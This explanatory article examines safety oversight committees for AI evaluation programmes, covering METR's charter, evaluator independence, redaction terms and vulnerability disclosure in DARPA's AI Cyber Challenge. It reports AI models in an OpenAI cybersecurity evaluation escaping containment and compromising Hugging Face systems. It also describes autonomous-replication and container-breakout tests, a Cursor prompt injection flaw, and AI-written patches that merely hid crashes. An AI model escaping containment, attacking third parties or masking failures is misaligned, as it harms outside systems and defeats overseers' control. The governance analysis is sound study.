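# Safety oversight committees for AI evaluation programmes

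## What these committees are for

A safety committee for an AI evaluation programme is a group, separate from the programme's staff, that reviews whether the programme's own activities could cause harm. An evaluation programme is any organised, continuing effort to test AI systems, such as a government institute, a nonprofit evaluator, a university benchmark, a yearly competition, or a test team inside an AI company. Most of this work endangers nobody, but testing whether an AI system can break into a computer or help someone make a weapon means writing tasks that call for those skills, running them, and recording what worked. Any of those steps can go wrong. Very few organisations have publicly set up such a committee, so ideas about how one should work come mostly from proposals and other fields.

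### Evaluations, benchmarks, competitions and programmes

An evaluation is the whole process of measuring what an AI system can do, including the tasks, the test conditions and the grading. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute evaluated the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic. The institute used simulated multi-step attacks and capture-the-flag challenges, in which the system has to find text hidden on a target computer. A benchmark is only a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which different people can run on different systems. The institute has one for container breakout, in which an AI agent escapes the sealed-off software environment it runs in.

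People in the field use the word "evaluation" in different ways. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy uses it for the whole process, including the benchmark. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), uses it only for the set of tasks and calls the larger activity a "testing run". The wider sense is more useful for thinking about harm, because the danger often lies in the test conditions, such as a model with its safeguards off or a live network connection, rather than in the questions.

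A competition adds entrants, a deadline and a reward. In *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* from Stanford AIMS, a university group that studies AI measurement, teams had from September to the end of November 2026 to submit code that predicted whether an AI system had answered a given question correctly. The organisers ran the code on unreleased recorded answers and graded it by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Top teams got a workshop talk and co-authorship of the resulting paper.

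The AI Security Institute as a whole is an example of an evaluation programme. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a scheme that starts with automated tests lasting a few days and, if the results look worrying, moves to weeks of work by human experts. A programme like this outlasts any single test and accumulates attack methods, secret questions and tools. The same awkward decisions about them recur, which is the main reason to attach a committee to the programme rather than to each test.

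### The tester's conduct, not the model's score

Suppose a programme finds that a model can carry out a cyberattack that nobody had automated before. The safety committee considers whether the test was worth building, whether it could have reached real computers while it ran, and who should now see the attack. This job is separate from the scientific question of whether the finding is correct, and from the decision to sell the model, which belongs to its developer or perhaps a regulator.

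The accuracy of an evaluation doesn't determine whether it causes harm. A programme can get the score right and still do damage along the way, and good scientific practice can even create the hazard. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs and to document any jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), including the methods and their effects. This is sound advice because it lets others check the result, but it also leaves the evaluator with a file of attacks that may still work, and someone has to decide who may read it.

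### How a testing programme does harm

A programme can cause harm by releasing dangerous information, by rewarding work on dangerous skills, or by damaging something while a test runs.

Release of information is the easiest to picture. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that evaluators hold sensitive material on how people can misuse AI systems, draw out harmful capabilities and remove safeguards. Grading rubrics for open-ended questions need particular care. Domain experts write them to list what a fully or partly correct answer must contain, so a rubric for a question about a dangerous biological procedure is a partial set of instructions, and leaking it could do more harm than leaking the question. But secrecy also means that outsiders can't check results whose methods they can't see, and developers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about.

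Rewards can cause harm less directly. Tech Policy Press described an OpenAI competition that explicitly sought new vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that someone could exploit to cause harm. The purpose was protective, since a developer can fix what entrants find. But the prize also pays people to get better at breaking models, and they keep those skills. A benchmark can have a similar effect without a prize if developers train their systems to score well on it. The evaluator's own preparation may also add to the danger. The AI Security Institute uses extra training and software tools to draw out a model's best performance, and it acknowledges that evaluators' work might produce systems riskier than the ones they received. It is hard to say how much harm rewards do, because much of the same work might have happened anyway.

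Minor contest rules can matter too. Stanford's competition requires the top ten teams to publish their code under an open licence to be included in the final ranking. This seems sensible for code that predicts test answers, but with the same rule in a contest for attack methods, the organisers would be committed to making the ten best attacks public before they had seen any entries.

A test can cause damage even if nothing is published and no prize is offered. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that in July 2026 models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past their containment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Evaluators can lower this risk by testing a harmless stand-in for the dangerous skill. The AI Security Institute does this where a direct test of large-scale harm would itself be dangerous, but it then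 has to show that success on the stand-in is evidence about the dangerous skill.

### Four bodies that do a different job

Judges decide who won or what grade someone gets, while a safety committee decides whether to offer a prize in the first place and whether anyone should publish the winning entry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, has an independent review panel to do the judging, and Stanford's organisers judge the top submissions by hand once the ranking is frozen. Tech Policy Press was also asking about judging when it asked who decides what counts as evidence in OpenAI's competition. A judge may properly give first prize to a brilliant attack, and the committee may still decide that nobody should publish it. It seems unwise to give both jobs to the same people, since judges have every reason to want striking entries.

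Conference ethics review happens after the experiment is over. At large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, technical reviewers can flag a submitted paper, and ethics reviewers then advise the organisers. The ethics reviewers can ask for changes or recommend rejection, but they can't undo the damage if a test has already harmed a server, and they never see private evaluations that don't become papers.

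A developer's board committee on safety is much more powerful, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the best-documented one. OpenAI (2024) first announced it as a group of four directors who would make recommendations to the full board. One was Sam Altman, the chief executive, whose own projects the group would review. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the changes OpenAI made that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, Altman was no longer a member, and the committee gained authority to delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

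In October 2025 OpenAI restructured into a for-profit company under the control of a nonprofit, and the committee stayed with the nonprofit. Under terms OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' profits, on safety and security issues, including the committee's decisions. Delaware also required that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, have no seat on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

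The committee has twice formally requested a delay to a model, and its requests for more data have held up others, according to Kolter's court testimony, cited by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. The group also notes that the committee's members are all part-time, and says it could find no public evidence of staff dedicated to helping them. Paul Christiano, a researcher with long experience of testing AI models in government, has since joined the committee, the OpenAI Foundation announced.

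All of this is about OpenAI's products. According to Fortune (2025), the committee's concerns range from technology that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot that harms its users' mental health. The committee receives test results as evidence about a model, whereas a safety committee for an evaluation programme would examine the tests themselves.

The distinction is not perfectly clear, because OpenAI is a tester as well as a developer. The Foundation describes the committee as governing safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", which is broad enough to cover the company's own evaluations. But OpenAI has not published how it interprets the scope of "safety and security", and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about earlier containment failures before the Hugging Face incident. The committee may well have authority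 over hazardous tests, but there is no public account of it approving or refusing one in advance.

Developers also bring in outside auditors. In December 2026 six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also said they would aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance by 31 January 2027. Both pledges are voluntary. OpenAI had already brought in four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

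Some audits come fairly close to a safety committee's work because they review the tester. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes "confirmatory" assessments, in which outsiders examine how a developer ran its tests and whether the conclusions are justified. However, these assessments check accuracy and reasoning, so a test could pass while putting a third party's computers at risk.

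Auditors who run their own tests can do harm in all the ways that other evaluators can. The usual safeguards for auditors protect their findings from commercial pressure. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than a hundred signatories asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, that AI companies neither own nor govern them, and that no payment depend on what they find. These conditions don't ensure that the evaluator's own work is safe, and an evaluator with full editorial control arguably has more need of someone who can advise it against publishing. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include disclosure periods, so a contract between assessor and company can address part of this risk without a committee.

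### How common they are

The one clear example in public documents is a committee that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, appointed to advise on its most dangerous activities when it was called ARC Evals. The committee's charter, ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, states that poorly supervised experiments could cause harm and that published methods could help others build harmful capabilities. The charter predates the name change, so it is good evidence that METR created the committee but weaker evidence that the committee is still active. No organisation is publicly known to have given a single committee power over disclosure, rule changes and the design of challenges (the tasks that a programme sets).

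Several existing arrangements resemble a safety committee but fall short of one. The AI Security Institute recruited an External Advisory Board that included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Such people could certainly review a hazardous test, but the institute presented them as part of the expertise it had gathered, which doesn't amount to a right to review its conduct. For day-to-day protection the institute relies on security measures, such as named access lists, code names and regular attempts to break into its own systems. Its research directors and external advisers also comment on test designs beforehand, as part of quality assurance. There are also shared standards, such as AEF-1, a checklist for independent evaluators that the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025 and that Transluce lists on its *Governance* page. The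 International Network's guide excludes adversarial testing, tests of AI agents and studies of human uplift (the extra ability that a person gains from an AI system), which are probably the areas where a safety committee would have most to do.

The true number of committees may be higher. Private evaluators often work under confidentiality agreements, and some may have an internal group that does this job under another name. Such a group can't do much to reassure outsiders who don't know it exists. It's also plausible that many programmes don't need a committee. One at Stanford's competition, where code runs against recorded answers, would have had very little to review.

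### What a full remit would contain

A committee's remit is the list of decisions it is entitled to review. No known charter contains a complete remit, so the one described here is inferred from the ways in which testing does harm. The committee would review whom the programme tells about a vulnerability, in what order, and how long the details stay private. It would review the release of questions, rubrics, logs, winning entries and results, and decide which test items stay secret. It would also review rule changes that affect what entrants may attack, what earns a reward or what entrants must publish. It would see proposals for hazardous challenges before anyone built them, including how hard the staff planned to push a model towards its best performance and which safeguards they planned to switch off. For tests that could reach real systems, it would review the containment and monitoring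 beforehand and decide who has stop authority, the power to halt a test or competition while it is running.

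## Membership, independence and powers

A committee's remit determines which decisions it sees, but not who its members are, how much they depend on the programme they review, or what happens when staff disagree with their objections. The charter of METR's Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee is only a few sentences long, so it can be examined in full.

### METR's charter, clause by clause

The charter dates from before December 2023, when METR dropped the name ARC Evals, according to METR's *Updates*, the list of its posts. The opening clause gives the organisation's purpose as developing methods that provide early warning of dangerous capabilities in large language models. At the time, ARC Evals mainly tested for "autonomous replication", an AI system's ability to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. In such a test, the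 system attempts this on a small scale, which probably explains why a small team of employees and contractors wanted outside advice about catastrophes.

ARC Evals accepts "primary responsibility" for ensuring that its activities don't impose unreasonable risk on society. The committee helps, but the organisation is still to blame for a bad decision. This seems right for an advisory body, since members who meet occasionally can't supervise daily experiments.

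The charter then requires that the risks be small compared to those AI developers impose, and that they bring commensurate benefits. This comparison makes some sense, because a test that adds a little danger to what companies are already doing may well be worth running. But the standard permits more risk as developers get more reckless. If a company's own experiments can end in a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, an evaluator could run a fairly alarming test and still call the added risk small. Only the requirement of commensurate benefits would then restrain the evaluator, and the charter has no method for weighing benefits.

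Under its charter, the committee can't legally bind or represent ARC Evals. It advises on the decisions and activities "with highest potential for catastrophic damages", and it may publicly criticise the organisation when members believe it has failed in its responsibility. This advisory remit leaves out much of what a full one would cover, such as leaks of secret test questions or badly timed disclosures of software flaws, which could hurt many people without being catastrophic. The charter also doesn't specify who decides which activities qualify. If the staff decide, the committee hears only about dangers that the staff have already noticed.

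The last line introduces the initial members. An early ARC Evals home page names two advisers to the project: Paul Christiano, who then ran its parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Advising the project is a different role from sitting on the committee, which the page doesn't mention.

It isn't clear who serves on the committee now, or whether it still meets. METR's About page doesn't mention it, and neither does any title or summary in the list of posts, which goes back to June 2023. This is only weak evidence that METR dissolved it, because a committee that gives private advice might not appear in either place. But it does show a flaw in the design. When a committee's only public power is criticism, outsiders can't tell whether it is satisfied or has stopped meeting. A yearly note recording that the members met,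 and what kinds of decision they saw, would fix this with little effort.

In an August 2026 post on its security, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties. The committee was set up to consider this sort of question, but METR ran the scan itself.

### Four parts of independence

A safety committee is independent if it can reach and voice a judgement that the programme's staff would dislike. There is no agreed test for this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions are sensible but mostly concern money. For a committee, it helps to ask who appoints and removes the members, who pays them, what information they can get, and whether they can publish their views.

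METR's charter is weak on appointment. ARC Evals chose the members, and the charter gives them no fixed term and no protection against removal. A programme will nearly always have to choose the initial members, because there is nobody else to do it. It could still give up the power to dismiss them, for example by appointing them for fixed terms and letting the sitting members choose their successors.

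The charter has no provision on pay for members. Paid members may hesitate to displease whoever pays them, while unpaid members may not find the time to read a long test plan. METR itself is funded mainly by donations. It has taken no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models), though it uses a significant amount of free model access from those companies. These funding rules protect METR's findings from influence by the companies it assesses, but they don't protect a committee from influence by METR.

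Access to information is probably the hardest part to arrange. The charter gives members no right to see any of it. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", so some material is closed even to most of its own staff. Much of the sensitive material also belongs to AI developers, who would have to agree before an outsider saw it. A committee could easily advise on a dangerous test without knowing which model METR planned to use or what that model had already done.

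Auditors have a similar problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. One or two committee members could see such information on the same terms, which the programme would need to write into its contracts with developers before a difficult case came up.

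The charter is strongest on freedom to publish, since it explicitly lets members criticise without anybody's approval. But a member who has signed a confidentiality agreement may be able to announce an objection but not explain it. Members can also only criticise what they know about, so the right to publish is less useful without a right to information.

### What each power prevents, and how it can fail

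Advice mostly helps staff notice things they have missed. A team that builds hacking tasks may not realise that one of them closely resembles a real hospital's system, but an outsider who knows hospitals might. Advice takes little effort to give and can come early, when a design is still easy to change. It fails when staff ignore it or ask for it only after they have booked the computers and announced the date.

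The power to criticise a programme publicly makes a committee's advice harder to ignore. METR depends on donors and on developers who trust it with secrets, so a public rebuke from its own committee would probably hurt it, but one might have little effect on a small university benchmark. Criticism tends to come after the decision, and it can add to the harm, because objecting to the release of an attack method draws attention to the method. Members may also save the power for something very serious and so never use it.

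A power to delay is useful when haste could cause harm. It can give a software maker time to fix a flaw, or staff time to test their containment before a competition opens. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has this power over the company's model releases. In an evaluation programme, however, delay can also be dangerous, because attackers may find a vulnerability while the committee is deciding whether to disclose it. A delay therefore needs an end date and a rule for what happens if no decision has been made by then.

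If the committee has a veto, the programme can't go ahead without its agreement, even when staff understand the committee's objection and want to proceed anyway. Staff can evade a veto by describing a hazardous project as routine, or by splitting it into pieces that each fall below the threshold for review. Members may refuse too much, since people will blame them for a disaster they allowed but seldom for useful research they blocked. A veto over publication could also suppress findings that embarrass a developer or a donor.

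Stop authority is separate because these other powers help little once a test is running. The early ARC Evals tests included a version of it at every step. The model proposed an action, and the researchers carried it out only if it was safe and legal. If an action could have done real harm, they simulated the result. For instance, when a model sent an email, a researcher intercepted it and replied in place of the intended recipient.

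The committee can decide in advance who on duty may halt a test and which signs oblige them to, much as boards that monitor medical trials agree on stopping rules. A committee that meets once a month couldn't check every step of even one agent, and nobody could do so for a large group of fast agents. The halting rules fail if nobody is watching the test, or if the person on duty hesitates because a halt would waste a week of work.

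A programme can give its committee different powers over different decisions. The power to advise is plausibly enough for most benchmark releases, and the power to delay suits disclosure, where people usually disagree about timing. A veto seems justified for a short list of challenges whose effects would be very hard to undo, such as tests of whether a system can help make a biological weapon. No programme is publicly known to have divided the powers this way.

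### The case for a veto

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a paper on military use of AI research, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that ethics review without the power to refuse restrains almost nobody. They identify three problems. Responsibility is spread over so many people that each can blame another. Institutions that hold back lose money and influence to those that don't. Institutions also produce paperwork instead of changing their decisions, which the paper calls ethics laundering.

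An advisory committee like METR's could be used for ethics laundering, since a programme could mention the committee in its reports whether or not it ever took the advice. A veto inside a single programme may not stop a hazardous test from being built, because an evaluator that refuses the work may lose it to a less careful one.

A small mathematical model illustrates the argument. If *n* people or bodies handle a decision in turn, and each coordinates with the others with probability *α*, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is *α*^(*n*−1)/*n*. With the paper's default values of *α* = 0.95 and *n* = 6, that share is about 0.13.

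Each institution also chooses a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1. Its payoff is *β*(1−*r*)*r̄* + *γr* − *κr*², where *r̄* is the average restraint of its competitors, *β* is the advantage from military funding, *γ* is the prestige from looking ethical, and *κ* is the cost of restraint. If all institutions face the same incentives, they settle at *r* = *γ*/(*β* + 2*κ*), which is 0.15 with the default values *β* = 0.8, *γ* = 0.3 and *κ* = 0.6. The share of harm prevented is the thoroughness of the ethics review (also from 0 to 1) multiplied by the enforceable share and by *r*. So even a perfectly thorough review prevents only about 2% of the harm.

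Adding a veto changes two of these numbers. The enforceable share becomes 1, and restraint becomes whatever level the veto enforces, so a perfectly thorough review with enforcement at 0.8 prevents 80% of the harm. The difference is large, but it follows directly from assuming a veto that always works, with committee members who never miss a danger and no projects hidden from them. The model makes the argument precise but provides no evidence for it, and Sahoo and colleagues call for studies of real veto decisions.

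It is also unclear how much of the argument applies to evaluation programmes. The veto that Sahoo and colleagues propose covers the transfer and deployment of research, "not inquiry or publication". Most of the harm an evaluation programme could do comes from inquiry and publication, by running a dangerous test or releasing an attack. They also suggest that institutions could delay publication while assessing the risks, which is closer to what a safety committee would need. A veto over tests still needs a separate argument, and the best one is probably that a test can damage other people's computers while it runs, which is not true of most academic research.

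The conditions that Sahoo and colleagues set for a veto are easier to transfer. Thresholds set in advance should trigger the veto, a group rather than one person should decide, and there should be a route of appeal and protection against retaliation. They also want people from the communities most exposed to the harm to have equal decision-making power, whereas many institutions would only consult them. For a cybersecurity programme, this might mean a seat for someone who maintains widely used software or runs a hospital's computers. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile actors could capture a veto body and that institutions will resist creating one.

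The paper cites nuclear inspections, export controls and institutional review boards as evidence that vetoes can work. Institutional review boards, which approve research on people, have a real veto, and a large amount of research still goes ahead. Under US federal rules, a board has at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, demand changes or refuse, and the institution's officials can't overturn a refusal. It can also suspend a study after unexpected serious harm to participants.

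Review boards protect the people who take part in a study, and under US rules they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. If researchers tested whether an AI system helps novices plan a biological attack, the board would check that the novices had consented and faced no undue risk, but assessing whether the published results would help an attacker is largely outside its remit. If the researchers tested the system without human participants, the study might never reach a board. The boards' powers are therefore a better model for a safety committee than their remit. Biosafety committees, which review laboratory work on dangerous organisms, are a closer model for its remit.

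### What outside evaluators could publish in late 2026

The only published terms for a safety committee's reports are METR's one sentence on criticism. Much more is available on what AI companies let outside evaluators publish. The situations are similar because an evaluator inside a company depends on it for information and may need to embarrass it, just as a committee may need to embarrass its programme.

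Anthropic's terms changed during the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a six-person METR team access like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company could not veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic could still require redactions of "certain sensitive findings", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

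It is unclear how narrow the redactions are. Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Since METR had extensive access to non-public data, this could in principle cover most of the evidence.

OpenAI's terms restrict access more. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the company was retreating from Altman's pledge.

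Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its six weeks on site are not comparable to an employee's access. A team of six from Apollo Research has four months. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request to see more. It can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

| Arrangement | What the company can do to the report | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
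|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Veto publication or redact any part | That Anthropic had these rights and made no redactions |
| METR's November review of Anthropic (METR) | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
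| Apollo Research at OpenAI (quoted by Mowshowitz) | Request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; staff conversations need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | How redactions and refused attestations limit the conclusions |

The right to tell readers that material has been removed may matter more than the exact wording of the redaction clause. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. It reveals none of the company's secrets and makes quiet censorship much harder. METR went a little further in March 2026. After seeing the full version of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, it publicly assessed the company's redactions, including how broad they were and whether the stated reasons held up (METR, 2026). A safety committee could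 ask for the same rights in its charter.

A company sometimes has good reason to redact an evaluator's report, which may contain a working attack. But it also has commercial reasons to cut material, and readers can't easily tell which reason applied. A committee with no stake in the company could read the full text and judge whether a cut was really about safety. OpenAI's pilot already has a rough version of this, since Transluce's complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can take a dispute there directly. But that committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, so it isn't neutral between OpenAI and its assessors.

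Formal rights don't remove the pressure to stay on good terms with those being overseen. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stood by its conclusions but called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public. It had also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently and that it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. Safety committee members hoping for reappointment would probably feel similar pressure.

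### Shared funders, staff and outlook

Some critics think no contract can make these evaluators independent, because they come from the same small community as the companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR was also working from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants.

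Critics also object to the outlook of some evaluators. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported attacks on them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has heavily funded AI safety. The early history of METR shows how these ties can overlap. Karnofsky advised ARC Evals and co-founded Open Philanthropy, which recommended about $1.5 million to ARC in 2022. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that ARC Evals was testing. These ties don't show that anybody softened a finding, but outsiders can't easily rule it out, which is roughly the critics' point.

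Commercial ties raise the same worry. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down. Refusing that much money is fairly good evidence of independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because it might receive another offer.

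METR's main response to concerns about funding is to draw on many sources. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, along with pooled funds, in which a manager makes grants from many donors' money. Open Philanthropy is not on METR's list of funders. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, which shows that this work can be funded without money from AI companies. Pooling makes it harder for one unhappy donor to punish an evaluator, but it does less to ensure a range of views among funders, because donors to the same fund often agree with each other.

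Disclosure is the other common response to conflicts of interest. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports, and OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for assessors. Brundage and colleagues go further, calling for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. They also propose a body to audit the auditors. Several of these researchers work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so they have an interest in auditing becoming a bigger business, although some of these rules would restrict their own careers.

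Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, puts less weight on who the evaluators are. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to rely on opaque expert judgement, so companies and evaluators should publish the evidence. The evaluator's friendships matter less if readers can check the reasoning. This seems right for most claims about how risky a model is, but it works less well for a safety committee, which will often handle evidence that nobody should publish, so the public has to rely on the members' judgement.

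A safety committee has an advantage over METR or Apollo Research because it can recruit from further outside the AI field. An evaluator needs dozens of people who understand frontier models, most of whom have worked with each other, while a committee needs perhaps one or two. Its other members could be a hospital security manager, someone who has sat on a biosafety committee, and a lawyer who has handled the disclosure of software flaws. None of them needs a career in AI or a grant from the same donors.

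## Disclosing vulnerabilities found during a test

Evaluation programmes can borrow most of their disclosure rules from software security, where companies and the people who find flaws in their products have argued about disclosure for decades. These rules work well when somebody can fix the flaw. They suit weaknesses in AI systems less well, and they barely apply to the discoveries that two AI companies reported in late 2026.

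### Who can fix what

A test can reveal a vulnerability in ordinary software or in the AI system itself. For example, the AI system may find a program that crashes when someone opens a malformed file, or a cleverly worded message may get an agent to hand over medical records.

Software maintainers can fix a defect by changing the code, but users then have to install the new version. The developer of an AI system can respond to a weakness by retraining the model or adding a filter. A company that has built a product on the model can also help, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment the agent makes. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, a fix reaches every user at once, which most software makers can't achieve.

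Vulnerabilities are hardest to fix in models that anyone can download. The developer can release a safer version, but people keep copies of the old one, and some have altered it or built it into products. Nobody can track all these copies or change them. An embargo (a period during which the details stay private) still gives the larger companies that host the model time to protect their users. But if a programme later publishes a working attack, some copies will probably remain vulnerable to it for as long as anyone runs them.

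Some flaws involve both a product and its underlying model. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies on reported flaws, mentions one in Cursor, an AI programming tool, that let an attacker run any code through a prompt injection, a malicious instruction that an AI system mistakes for a legitimate one. Cursor patched the flaw. A product maker can often do this by limiting what the agent may run, even if the underlying model remains just as vulnerable to prompt injection.

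### From discovery to publication

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a vulnerability first tells those who can fix it, then tells the public once it is fixed or an agreed period has passed. Before reporting the flaw, the finder reproduces it and checks that it is a security problem. The private report can go to the vendor directly, through a bug bounty (a scheme that pays for reports), or through a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). A coordinator is most useful when several vendors' products share a flaw, or when the finder can't work out whom to contact.

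The two sides then need an embargo. Finders often allow 90 days, then publish whether or not the vendor has finished the fix. The deadline gives the vendor time to work but also a reason to hurry, since without one it could leave its customers exposed indefinitely.

Whether a flaw is fixed in time depends a lot on how it is reported. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, found that vendors have kept meeting these deadlines. Google's Chrome team fixed outside reports in a median of 44 days in 2025, and in 2026 it took 16 to 26 days to fix those that named an AI system as the finder. Vendors also fixed 351 of the 376 flaws that Project Zero, a Google team of expert flaw-hunters, reported between 2019 and 2021. But outside maintainers fixed only 5 to 26% of the reports sent to them in bulk. This low rate predates language models, but an evaluation that runs hundreds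 of agents over popular software can easily produce reports in bulk, and a programme that forwards them all unchecked shouldn't expect many fixes by day 90.

Publication is the last step, and it carries its own risk because users may not have installed the fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. According to the survey, among flaws added within 90 days of their public record, the median time from record to catalogue was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Most flaws never enter the catalogue, but users may have less than a week to deal with one that does.

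### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge is the best-documented case of an AI competition that had to disclose real defects. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a health research agency. Teams built systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a different survey with the same short title, reconstructed the final from the organisers' records. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final, and in August 2025 their systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on AI models. A patch earned up to six points, and proof of a flaw earned up to two.

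The organisers copied real software and planted 63 defects in the copies. Most were artificial and needed no disclosure because they never entered the public code. But the original software had defects of its own, and the organisers wanted the systems to find them. Eight of the challenges contained no planted defect. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Scoring*, published before the final, announced that real defects would earn points and that the agency would disclose them under the Linux Foundation's best practices. According to DARPA (2024), a system had already found a real bug in SQLite3, a widely used database, at the 2024 semifinal, and it was reported to the project under SQLite3's own guidelines.

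After the final, the Open Source Security Foundation brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a specialist organisation, to handle the real defects. OSTIF chose a security firm, Ada Logics, to confirm each one before any maintainer heard about it. Woeste reported in *Hack to the Future* that the firm reproduced 27 issues over several rounds of testing. Not all of them needed reporting. The Apache POI project, for instance, tells its users to expect any type of error when processing documents, so a finding that only triggers an error there isn't a security flaw. An automated testing service had already found another of the issues, which the project hadn't yet fixed.

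On the day of the results, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported 18 real vulnerabilities and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 vulnerabilities across ten projects, 12 of them patched by the competing systems. The totals probably changed as people checked and regrouped the findings, which is a good reason to confirm findings before announcing them.

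Kudu Dynamics, the contractor that organised the competition, worked with OSTIF and Ada Logics to contact each project privately, usually by email or through a security mailing list. They sent proof of the flaw and advice on repairing it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the details then stayed private until the maintainers released a fix or a standard 90 days had passed. DARPA also held back the competition's data. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives October 2025 as the planned release date, "pending disclosure to maintainers".

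In several cases the maintainers also received a patch that a competing system had written. This can save a volunteer a lot of work if the patch is correct. Zhang and colleagues tested two AI coding agents on the planted defects, using 2025 models, and had experts read the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches only hid the crash, and others broke something the tests didn't cover. The two most successful teams in the competition did better, but roughly a fifth of their patches were still wrong. Someone should therefore read each patch before sending it to a maintainer, who may trust it.

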